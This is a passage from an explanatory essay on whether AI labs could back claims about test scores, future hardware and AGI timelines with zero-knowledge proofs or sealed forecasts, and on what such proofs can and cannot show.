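| "Our model scored 80% on this test" | A new version of the test, set by a checker | Whether the test measures anything useful |
| "We have a design that would work on future hardware" | Zero-knowledge proof | When anyone will build the hardware |
| "AGI will arrive by 2034" | Sealed or public forecast | Whether it is true, until 2034 |
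| "This trend will continue" | None | Whether it will |

In principle, a lab could also prove a test score in zero knowledge, by committing to its model and proving that the model produced certain answers. At present, this would take too much computation for large models, because every step the model runs has to be proved. The program behind Google's proof ran for several billion steps. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion calculations for each fragment of a word, so writing a single page takes thousands of times as many steps as Google's program did.

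Proofs of this kind also verify only calculations, not the origin of the data. A lab could prove that a secret list of numbers doubles every four months, but not that the numbers are real measurements of its models. Google avoided this problem because its claim was about the circuit itself, which the program could test directly.

A more basic obstacle to proving a judgement about the future is that a zero-knowledge proof needs a procedure that can examine the secret and return "correct" or "incorrect", as Carol's 28 tests do for a sudoku. No such procedure exists for the claim that AI will keep improving at its present rate. When titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, both matched the past closely but gave very different predictions for 2030. A zero-knowledge proof that secret data fits one of the curves would not show which prediction is right.

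The organisation in Taylor's example could therefore have proved some of its claims. If its secret reasons included a technique that already worked, it could have shown this by solving problems that no public system could solve, but it could not have proved that the technique would lead to AGI within 20 years.

Even that limited demonstration would have had a drawback, because rivals would learn from a successful proof that the thing is possible. Gidney compares this to George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. If ideas for improving AI are plentiful and knowledge of which ones work is scarce, a proof hides the idea but still reveals some of the scarce knowledge. Making the proof more convincing to a sceptical public also makes it more convincing to a competitor who had been wondering whether to try.

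A sealed statement carries much less of this risk, since it shows only that somebody has written something down. In 2019, the organisation could have hashed its reasons with a random string and set a date for revealing them, without telling its rivals anything new.
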